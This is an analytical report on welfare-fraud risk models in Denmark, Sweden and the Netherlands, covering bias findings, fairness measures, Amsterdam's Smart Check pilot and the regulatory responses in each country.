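The last step is a legal requirement. A minister told parliament in April 2023 that authorities cannot stop a benefit solely because of a register match (Folketinget, *DIU Alm.del*, 2023). The models therefore only support decisions. They cover only people who already receive a benefit, and investigators also receive tips from neighbours, the police and other authorities. Municipalities, which investigate cases about sickness and unemployment benefits, receive the names on the list but are not told how the models work.

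It is unclear how many models there are. Amnesty's figure of up to 60 dates from 2019 and includes models for purposes other than fraud control. When the data protection authority surveyed public-sector AI in 2023, Udbetaling Danmark described six "control solutions", according to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025). Both figures could be right, because one solution may contain several models.

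### Unusual households and foreign ties

Amnesty obtained redacted documents on four models.

| Model | What it checks | How it works | Some known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious employment | Maternity and paternity benefits | Learns from about 30 known fraud cases | Length of contract, pay rise before leave, employer owned by family |
| Unusual sickness absence | Sickness benefit | Groups similar patterns of absence and picks out the odd ones | Redacted |
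| Really single | Extra money for single parents and single pensioners | Looks for unusual households | Income, size of home, time in the area, partners lived with |
| Model abroad | Undeclared moves abroad | Learns from past cases | Citizenship, entry and exit, property, bank account |

"Really single" uses a method called an isolation forest. The software splits the data at random, for example at a certain income or number of rooms, and keeps splitting until each person is alone in a group. People with a rare combination of traits get high scores because it takes fewer splits to separate them than people who resemble thousands of others.

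The method does not learn from fraud cases, so a high score means only that a household is unusual. This may be a useful sign that a parent who claims to be single lives with a partner. But Amnesty worries about people whose households are unusual for innocent reasons, such as pensioners who live with their children and grandchildren, an arrangement more common among migrants. In GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's researchers add that inputs about housing and residence appeared to strongly influence the score. Udbetaling Danmark has not published how often this model's flags are correct, and that figure is needed to weigh the score's usefulness against Amnesty's concern.

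"Model abroad" estimates how strongly each person is tied to other countries, particularly those outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It measures each person's ties relative to other recipients', so some people will always have "strong" ties, even if everyone's ties are weak. The documents describe the score as a way to refine the search, not as a direct sign of fraud. Amnesty replies that the agency treats the score as a sign of fraud in practice, because it gives priority to people with medium or strong ties outside the area.

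A model that checks for undeclared emigration can hardly leave out foreign ties. There may also be a legal reason to treat EEA countries differently from others, because EU rules often let people keep their pension when they move within the EEA. Still, the model will give a pensioner with Turkish citizenship who never leaves Denmark a higher risk score than one with only Danish ties.

A few chance findings can change who the "fictitious employment" model flags, because it relies on about 30 known fraud cases. The model compares how common each trait is among those cases and among other claims, then combines the results into one score. A trait that appears in three of the fraud cases has a frequency of 10%. If a fourth case turns up, the frequency rises to 13%, and the trait counts for a third more.

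### What Amnesty could not test

Amnesty proposed a joint audit of the models in January 2024. Udbetaling Danmark refused, and later refused to release code or data, because the data were sensitive and the details could help people cheat. Amnesty then asked for the models' results broken down by claimant group. The agency answered that it did not hold the demographic data and continually overwrote its lists of high-risk cases.

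Amnesty therefore could not calculate a false positive rate for any group. It found that the models *risk* discriminating, based on their design. If the agency's answers are complete, the agency could not have calculated these rates either. Deleting the lists protects claimants' privacy, as Amnesty acknowledges, but the agency could keep totals for each group without keeping the names.

Amnesty also carried out 34 interviews with officials, researchers, journalists and claimants, including six women who had come to Denmark as refugees. Another 12 people, all with disabilities, took part in two focus groups. One interviewee compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun". The interviews are good evidence that investigations can be frightening, but they are less useful for assessing the models, because advocacy organisations helped to find the participants and claimants do not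 usually learn whether an algorithm flagged them or a neighbour reported them.

### The agency's replies

Amnesty calls the linking of registers mass surveillance because it covers millions of people, including household members who have not applied for benefits. It also objects to the use of social media and the reported use of location data in fraud investigations. The board of Udbetaling Danmark replied that the Joint Data Unit uses only ordinary personal data from public authorities and nothing from Facebook, Google, telephone companies or private data suppliers.

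The board and Amnesty are partly talking about different organisations. The board answered for the Joint Data Unit, whereas Amnesty also criticises municipal investigators, who have legal powers to obtain medical records and bank information. They also disagree about health data. Amnesty lists a register of health data from the regions, while the board says it uses no sensitive data but does use people's contact with municipalities and regions to locate them. A record of contact with a region could reveal that someone has had hospital treatment, even if the record contains no diagnosis.

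The board defended the scale of the data processing with figures for one check, on pensioners who may have taken their pension abroad without being entitled to. The software ruled out 98% of pensioners. The agency opened 351 cases from the remainder in 2023 and made 36 decisions that will prevent DKK 9.2 million in wrongful future payments, or about DKK 256,000 per decision. If the 36 decisions came from those 351 cases, about 10% of investigations led to a decision. Judging whether the check is proportionate would also require knowing what the other 315 pensioners went through, which the board does not report.

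In response to the charge of discrimination, the board said that the unit has no legal power to use data on ethnicity or religion and does not do so. The unit does use citizenship, which the board says is not sensitive personal data. That is correct under data protection law, but using data on citizenship and household patterns may still discriminate indirectly, because both can be correlated with ethnic origin.

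Amnesty believes the models fall under the AI Act's ban on social scoring and wants Denmark to pause them until the agency has proved otherwise. The board says its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and serve to ensure correct payment. The board's argument is stronger where the data are relevant to the benefit, which is the test the European Commission adopted in guidelines a few months later. The size of someone's home is relevant to whether they live alone. Citizenship is a harder case because it is weak evidence of where a person lives now.

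The board also says that it does not profile people to predict their future behaviour, but evaluating someone's present circumstances also counts as profiling, so this does not rule out that it profiles people.

### Reviews of the Danish system

The employment minister sent the board's statement to parliament in December 2024 with a covering letter, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse* (2024). Members of parliament already knew more than the public because the agency had given the digitalisation committee a confidential briefing in August 2023, which the employment committee also received later.

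In February 2025, the ombudsman criticised Udbetaling Danmark over access to information, not the fairness of the models. The case involved the agency's answers to the 2023 AI survey. The ombudsman rejected the idea that, when factual information formed part of the basis for a decision, an authority can generally leave it out because it is wrong, outdated or imprecise. He asked the agency to reopen the case.

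Some changes came before Amnesty's report. A ministerial answer of June 2023, also in Folketinget's *DIU Alm.del* (2023), describes a greater focus on matching registers when people apply and on documenting that each match is necessary. The think tank Justitia had recommended similar steps. Checking at the application stage is kinder to claimants, who may otherwise have to repay months of benefits. The board's later statement defends the models and announces no changes. The agency says its supervisors include the ministries that assign its tasks, the appeals board and the data protection authority, and that it has internal and external auditors. It does not mention any independent test of how the models treat different groups.

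### The Swedish model for parental benefits

Försäkringskassan pays a temporary allowance to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. It automated this benefit in 2005, according to its *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026). Software approves and pays claims that meet the rules and have complete information, and caseworkers handle the rest, so most claims could be paid without an official reading them. From 2013, the agency also used a machine-learning model that scored claimants and sent those with the highest scores to an investigator for close review.

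The journalists first asked Försäkringskassan about its models in October 2021, and the agency refused their requests for three years. When they requested, as an experiment, figures it had already published in its annual reports, it said these were confidential. They then found a 2018 report by the social insurance inspectorate (ISF), a separate authority that supervises the agency. The inspectorate had tested the model and concluded that it "does not pass for equal treatment". It gave the journalists its data on request, although Försäkringskassan had refused to release the same dataset.

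The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. It had chosen 1,047 of them at random, and the model had chosen the other 5,082. This mix makes the dataset valuable, because the random cases show how often each group really makes mistakes, while the others show whom the model suspects. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* gives these results:

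| Group, compared with its opposite | Times as likely to be selected | Times as likely to be flagged despite a correct claim | Whose flags are more often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | Men's, by a factor of 1.08 |
| People with a foreign background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | Theirs, by a factor of 1.20 |
| People without a degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 | Theirs, by a factor of 1.19 |
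| People with below-median income | Almost 3 | Over 3 | Theirs, by a factor of 1.09 |

A person with a "foreign background" was born abroad or has two parents who were. The model was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and people with higher incomes.

The evidence of bias is clearest for women. The random sample showed that they make no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and its flags on them were less likely to be correct. The other three groups were also selected more often, but flags on them were not less likely to be correct. A defender of the model could argue that the agency had at least as much reason to investigate people with a foreign background, because flags on them were more likely to be correct than flags on people with a Swedish background. However, the false positive rate was also higher for people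 with a foreign background.

Lighthouse Reports partly answers this defence by comparing each group's share of mistakes with its share of investigations. If a group makes 30% of all mistakes, it should perhaps make up about 30% of those the agency investigates. By this standard, the model selected too many people from all four groups. This comparison is less certain than the selection figures because it relies on the 1,047 random cases.

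The dataset also covers only one benefit in one year, and it records mistakes but not whether they were deliberate. The model selected only about one case for every 190 applications, so even people in the groups it selected most often were unlikely to be investigated. The journalists received a separate version of the data for each characteristic and could not combine them, so they could not test how the model treated women with a foreign background, who may have fared worse than women overall or people with a foreign background overall.

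### Försäkringskassan's own fairness test

Försäkringskassan rejected the inspectorate's findings in 2018 and questioned whether the inspectorate's tests were an accepted way to measure equal treatment. The agency later designed its own procedure. The journalists obtained a description of the procedure but not the results, and it is uncertain whether the agency ever used it.

In the first step, the agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people whom the model selects. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If the group passes, the agency does no further tests. If it fails, the agency moves to the second step, where it compares the group's share of those selected with its share of those who had made mistakes, and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. If the group fails both steps, the case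 goes to the agency's lawyers, who can still approve the model.

These limits are very generous. Suppose 60% of applicants are women and the model selects 790 women and 210 men. Men's share falls by just under half, from 40% of applicants to 21% of those selected, and women's share rises by 19 points. Both changes pass the first step, so the agency would not check whether the flags on women were less accurate, even though the model selects almost four times as many women as men.

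When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only higher education failed the first step, and every group passed the second. The agency could have kept using the model without adjusting it.

The agency's estimate of fraud, its main argument for secrecy, is also open to question. The agency says it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion a year in this allowance, including SEK 800 million to parents who cheat deliberately. Caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating intent. That rule classed almost a quarter of the incorrect applications as fraudulent, while a threshold of four days would have classed just over 6% that way.

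Lighthouse Reports also points to the small number of convictions. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases in 2022 and reported 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures show that most people the agency investigates for suspected fraud are never convicted of it, but not that fraud is rare, since intent is hard to prove.

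### The agency's defence and the end of the model

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the journalists' calculations, but argued that being selected for investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that people who are entitled to the benefit get it whether or not the model flags them. This may be true of the final outcome, but an investigation can delay money that a family needs for rent, and the model made some groups much more likely to be investigated.

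Amnesty International (2024) called for an immediate end to the system. Amnesty had helped review the journalists' method, so its support is not independent confirmation. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025 and cited the Lighthouse article as one reason. In its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked what data the agency used, how many people were affected and whether there was an impact assessment.

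The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). An agency under inquiry can thus avoid a ruling by switching off its system, which leaves other agencies no clearer about what the law allows.

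Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model to check whether it complied with the AI Act. The agency also said it no longer needed the model because employers now report absence data, which it expects to be fairly accurate. It can use these data to check whether a parent was away from work on the days claimed, which is a much fairer basis for suspicion than resemblance to people who made mistakes in the past.

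Försäkringskassan still uses other risk profiles. One compares sickness benefit with the wages that employers report for the same period. A pilot project combines a selection model with network analysis, after the agency found that 8% of a group accounted for 80% of deliberate overpayments. The agency reports that the pilot has led to larger repayment claims and more police reports than its ordinary checks, but it gives no false positive rate. It says that it assesses the risk of discrimination before it starts using an AI system that could discriminate, and that the Act's ban on social scoring limits which data it may use in risk profiles.

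Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), doubts that such precautions are enough. It examined seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, and concluded that the state's work against ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals is not effective. The agencies mostly react to incidents and do too little to identify risks beforehand. In its reply, the Swedish government (Regeringen) agreed and noted that agencies are unsure which methods they may use to look for ethnic discrimination. It asked the Equality Ombudsman to help them.

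### Sweden's AI money and the AI workshop

Försäkringskassan has become one of the main recipients of Swedish AI funding. The government's budget for 2026 has SEK 479 million for AI and data and about SEK 500 million a year for 2027–2030, according to *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025), an article by the technology industry association TechSverige. The "workshop" is an AI-verkstad, a shared set of computing resources, tools and support for the whole public sector, which Försäkringskassan is building with the Tax Agency.

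Each of the two agencies received SEK 100 million for the workshop in 2026. The government expects to give each the same amount every year through 2030, for a total of SEK 1 billion, but has so far allocated only the first SEK 200 million (about €17 million). Sweden is therefore spending almost as much on the workshop in one year as Denmark's Strategic Approach has for four years.

Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* (2026), the government's decision of 8 January, sets these conditions:

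- A small-scale version must be in use by 1 July 2026.
- The agencies may offer only services that existing law and their technical and organisational resources allow.
- They must work closely with the finance ministry and, where relevant, consult others, including business.
- They must report on the work by 13 January 2027.

The decision does not require fairness tests, a public register of systems or consultation with claimants. It came four days before the deadline for the two agencies' study of whether and how to build the workshop. The government gives efficiency, better services and savings as its reasons, but unlike Denmark's Task Force, it sets no target for hours saved.

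In a separate document, its instructions to Försäkringskassan for 2026, the government requires the agency to report how it ensures that its use of AI is ethical, secure and non-discriminatory. TechSverige's *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas* (2025) says that more than a hundred authorities have to report on their capacity to use AI. Försäkringskassan has to describe its precautions, but doing so is not a condition for receiving money, and its answer contains no figures on how its models treat different groups.

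*Målet för AI-verkstaden*, a page from the Swedish Tax Agency (Skatteverket), promises that the workshop will provide AI tools, legal guidance and a safe test environment. One of the first tools finds and masks personal data in documents before an authority releases them. The workshop is not a fraud-control programme, but its infrastructure could also run risk models, and the government has set no separate rules for that use.

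More money may not lead to much more automation. Försäkringskassan (2025) warned that the agency's AI plans depended on skills and changes in the law as well as money. The inspectorate later found that the design of benefit rules, a lack of reliable digital information and the upkeep of old IT systems limit what the agency can automate. According to Försäkringskassan's *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen*, the inspectorate sees a risk that political expectations exceed what is possible, and the agency had no objections to the inspectorate's report.

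The government has also increased funding for IMY's AI sandbox, where authorities can get help with data protection rules. *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the action plan for the national AI strategy, says the aim is to make it easier for the public sector to use AI. IMY therefore receives money to help agencies adopt AI while also supervising them.

### What outsiders could learn in each country

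| | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Design and inputs | Redacted documents on four models | Refused |
| Code | Refused | Refused |
| Results by group | Agency says it has no such data | 6,129 cases from 2017, from the inspectorate |
| Agency's fairness tests | None published | Method released, results refused |

Försäkringskassan did not open its files, despite Sweden having one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws. Lighthouse Reports has made similar requests in nine countries and found the agency the least transparent by a large margin. Udbetaling Danmark was more forthcoming, agreeing to two meetings and providing some documents. The Swedish journalists still learned more about the results, because a second authority had its own copy of the data and took a different view of what the public could see. Udbetaling Danmark's answers suggest that Denmark had no such dataset.

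Both agencies say that openness would help people cheat. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret, such as the exact weight of an input that a claimant could manipulate, but not for withholding error rates by sex or country of birth, since claimants can't change where they were born to avoid an investigation. The Swedish inspectorate published such results in 2018, and the Swedish agency kept using the model for another seven years.

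Udbetaling Danmark could produce similar figures if it investigated some randomly chosen cases and kept the totals for each group. The national statistics office could perhaps help with data the agency lacks. Random investigations would take staff time from cases that look more suspicious. In the Swedish data, they made up about a sixth of all investigations.

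## The Netherlands: benefit scandals and Amsterdam's fairness trial

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A risk-scoring model helped officials choose whom to check. But the families lost so much mainly because of the benefit law and the way officials applied it, so a fairer model alone would not have prevented their losses.

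### The childcare benefits scandal

Childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay for childcare. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had paid their own share and kept proof. If some of the proof was missing, it reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A parent who received €10,000 but could not document €500 of her own share would owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

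At an earlier step, the model scored applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to officials using nationality outside the model when looking for organised fraud.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused over six years. Many families went into debt and some into poverty. A parliamentary committee found in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers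 and officials.

The government's rules for compensation help to separate the harm done by officials from the harm done by the model. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They asked for too many documents.
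- They carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- They refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of these mentions a risk score. The law and official practice largely determined how much a family lost, while the model affected which families came under suspicion. If the tax authority had chosen families at random and treated them this way, it would have ruined different families just as badly. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount in doubt, most debts would have been far smaller, though people without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks.

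### The cost of compensation

About 70,000 people had applied for compensation by October 2026, and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The government made €11.6 billion available in 2025, which fell to €11.3 billion after it returned money it had not spent that year, according to answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). That is about €257,000 per recognised victim, although the budget also pays for other things, such as support from municipalities, and the government has not yet spent all of it.

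The government wants to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date and that each year of delay costs about €200 million. More than 20,000 parents had claimed for additional damage by June 2026. The committee that originally handled these claims would have needed another 10 to 20 years, so the government opened a faster route with standard amounts. About 75 parents signed a settlement through this route in its first six months.

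According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, who each received €30,000 or more in compensation, and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings. If NRC is right, these parents make up almost half of all those recognised and received at least €600 million in total.

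Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the tax authority's mailing records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent responded. Finding out who was really a victim would mean reassessing every parent, which she refuses to do because it would cause delay and distress. Her argument is a good reason to doubt NRC's figure, but it also means the government can't produce a better one.

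Money cannot repair all of the harm. Some families had children taken into care, and the government had promised to review the files. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a legal instrument that let public bodies pool their data to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, debts and health insurance. Software compared the pooled data with a risk model and flagged people who might merit an investigation. According to the campaign group Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, authorities used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

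Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state over the SyRI legislation, the trade union federation FNV joined them, and they won in February 2020. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains that it violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with that right if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the people affected, and the court held that a state has a "special responsibility" for this balance when it applies new technology. SyRI did not meet this standard because its use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

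The judges accepted that fraud detection met a "pressing social need", as OpenGlobalRights notes with some disappointment in *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. Because the lack of safeguards already decided the case, they did not rule on whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under the GDPR or whether the legislation was clear enough to serve as a legal basis. They saw a risk of discrimination but could not measure it, since the state had not disclosed the model.

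A government could therefore respond to the judgment with a more open system. The same article of the Convention binds Denmark, so although a Dutch district court's ruling has no force there, its reasoning could help a claimant challenge Udbetaling Danmark's largely secret models.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department started work on Smart Check, a system to screen new applications for welfare benefits. It wanted the system to be open and fair, unlike SyRI. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The department wanted a model to make the first selection instead of the caseworker, so that it would investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It forecast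 savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided substitutes for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

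log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here p is the risk score, b is a constant, and each f is a curve the software learns from past cases. Staff can see how much an applicant's savings, for example, raised or lowered the score. The model flagged everyone with a score above 0.56.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, when the model flagged a case, one enforcement officer would check whether the flag made sense, another would investigate, and an employee from a different department would make the decision. The city also wrote data protection and human rights assessments and trained staff on the danger of trusting the model too much.

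The training data were weaker than the rest of the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they included only people the city had already chosen to investigate. City staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

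This difference changes what a score means. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and the two groups are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. Among real applicants, the odds must be scaled down:

1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%

An applicant just above the threshold would then look more likely than not to deserve investigation, even though the true chance was about one in eleven.

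### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city let journalists test its work. It could not legally share data on individuals, so it ran the journalists' analyses itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to do this accurately, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but they found no sign that it had altered the numbers. The totals for the original model show how much the findings depend on the choice of measure.

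| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure because flags on them were more often mistaken. The Swedish model for parental benefits had a similar pattern for people with a foreign background.

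Amsterdam chose the third measure, the "false positive share". The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so the burden should fall equally on every group. It rejected the second measure because that measure mainly describes how efficient the model is.

The choice is defensible, but it does not give honest applicants in each group the same chance of being flagged. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate. If the city had cut the false positive share to 13.7% for both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of honest non-Dutch applicants and 26% of honest Dutch ones.

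### Bias and reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Experts examined the applications it flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

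The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found that the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Leaving out nationality had not worked, presumably because other facts about applicants were correlated with it. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose there are 100 cases, and investigators found a problem in 20 of 30 non-Western cases but only 30 of 70 Western ones. These weights remove the difference:

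| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, problem found | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Western, problem found | 30 | 1.17 | 35 |
| Western, no problem | 40 | 0.875 | 35 |

After reweighting, half of the cases in each group count as problems, so the model is less likely to link facts associated with a non-Western nationality to problems. In Amsterdam, this made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

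The developers had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared worse after the change. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also widened, reflecting the usual trade-off between fairness measures.

### Advice and objections

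The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others that advises the city on behalf of claimants, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, in response to its objections, reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

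The department was looking for significant errors as well as fraud, so the 3% understates what it hoped to find. But the council objected to the screening itself, and a bias test cannot answer that objection. An extra safeguard might not have won members over either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a study of benefit recipients' views that uses Smart Check as an example, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in such systems only slightly.

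Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected to the reweighting. He wrote that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city tested one characteristic at a time, so it could not rule this out.

The elected city council had little say. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the department was informing the council rather than asking for its vote.

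### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The city had built it to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs, and its bias had reversed.

| Selection by | More often wrongly flagged: nationality | More often wrongly flagged: sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
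| Reweighted model, test | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for a population in which few applications deserve investigation, and that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction.

The gap between women and men may be partly due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrong flags. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. The pilot was therefore too small to measure bias precisely. All of its error rates also depend on city staff correctly judging which flags were wrong.

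The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the trial conflict. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with no caseworker results from the same months.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. At the forecast saving of €2.4 million a year, the model would have paid for itself in under three months, but nothing in the pilot suggested it would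 save that much.

### Did the safeguards work?

By one reading, Amsterdam's safeguards worked. The city tested for bias before anyone could be harmed, tested again on real applicants, published its work and stopped when the results were poor. Few agencies have done as much. The tests also revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

Stopping the model did not remove that bias. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says going back was a decision to accept a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold officials.

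De Zwart agrees that the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but says it still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He thinks a government should not use data about people's past to judge what they will do. He would rather see an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them. IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

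This criticism applies to caseworkers too, since they also judge applicants by their experience with earlier ones. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, accepts that and says the council always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates want less suspicion of claimants, whoever does the selecting. The city has limited power to provide this because, as its spokesperson said, national law obliges municipalities to punish.

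The safeguards showed that the model performed badly, but they could not settle whether the city should screen every applicant for suspected errors. The city gave neither the claimants' council nor the elected council a vote on that question before the pilot.

### The digitalisation strategy and the algorithm register

National policy now puts more weight on standards for AI than on particular welfare tools. The Dutch Digitalisation Strategy of 2025 covers all levels of government and sets priorities for speeding up their digital work. An implementation programme is under way, according to a government letter to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2025). In the strategy, the government promises common AI standards that independent auditors can check. The interior ministry's letter on this work, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse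 Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), contains no budget for the standards, no target for hours saved and no project for benefit casework.

The Dutch government launched a national algorithm register in early 2022. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it held 675 descriptions at the start of 2025 and 1,450 by 5 June 2026, when 513 organisations were affiliated with it. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined.

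Registration is not a general legal duty. The lower house passed a non-binding motion calling for central government to register all new high-risk algorithms and test them for effects on human rights, as Computable reported. In September 2025 the state secretary for digitalisation, Eddie van Marum, decided against a legal duty for the time being, relying instead on the planned standards and on ministries' promise to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The human rights assessment that Amsterdam carried out is also only recommended, and Van Marum promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether it would become more binding.

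Nobody knows what share of algorithms the register covers, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Van Marum asked the government's audit service to examine how complete the register is. One partial measure comes from the tax authority, which by June 2025 had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms and dealt with 39 of them, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The agency that now pays childcare benefit, Dienst Toeslagen, was not due to register its algorithms until 2026, a year later than the tax authority and customs.

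Agencies can also withhold some of the models that matter most to claimants. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer says agencies may leave out a risk-selection algorithm, or publish only part of its description, if the details would help people cheat. They must be able to justify the omission.

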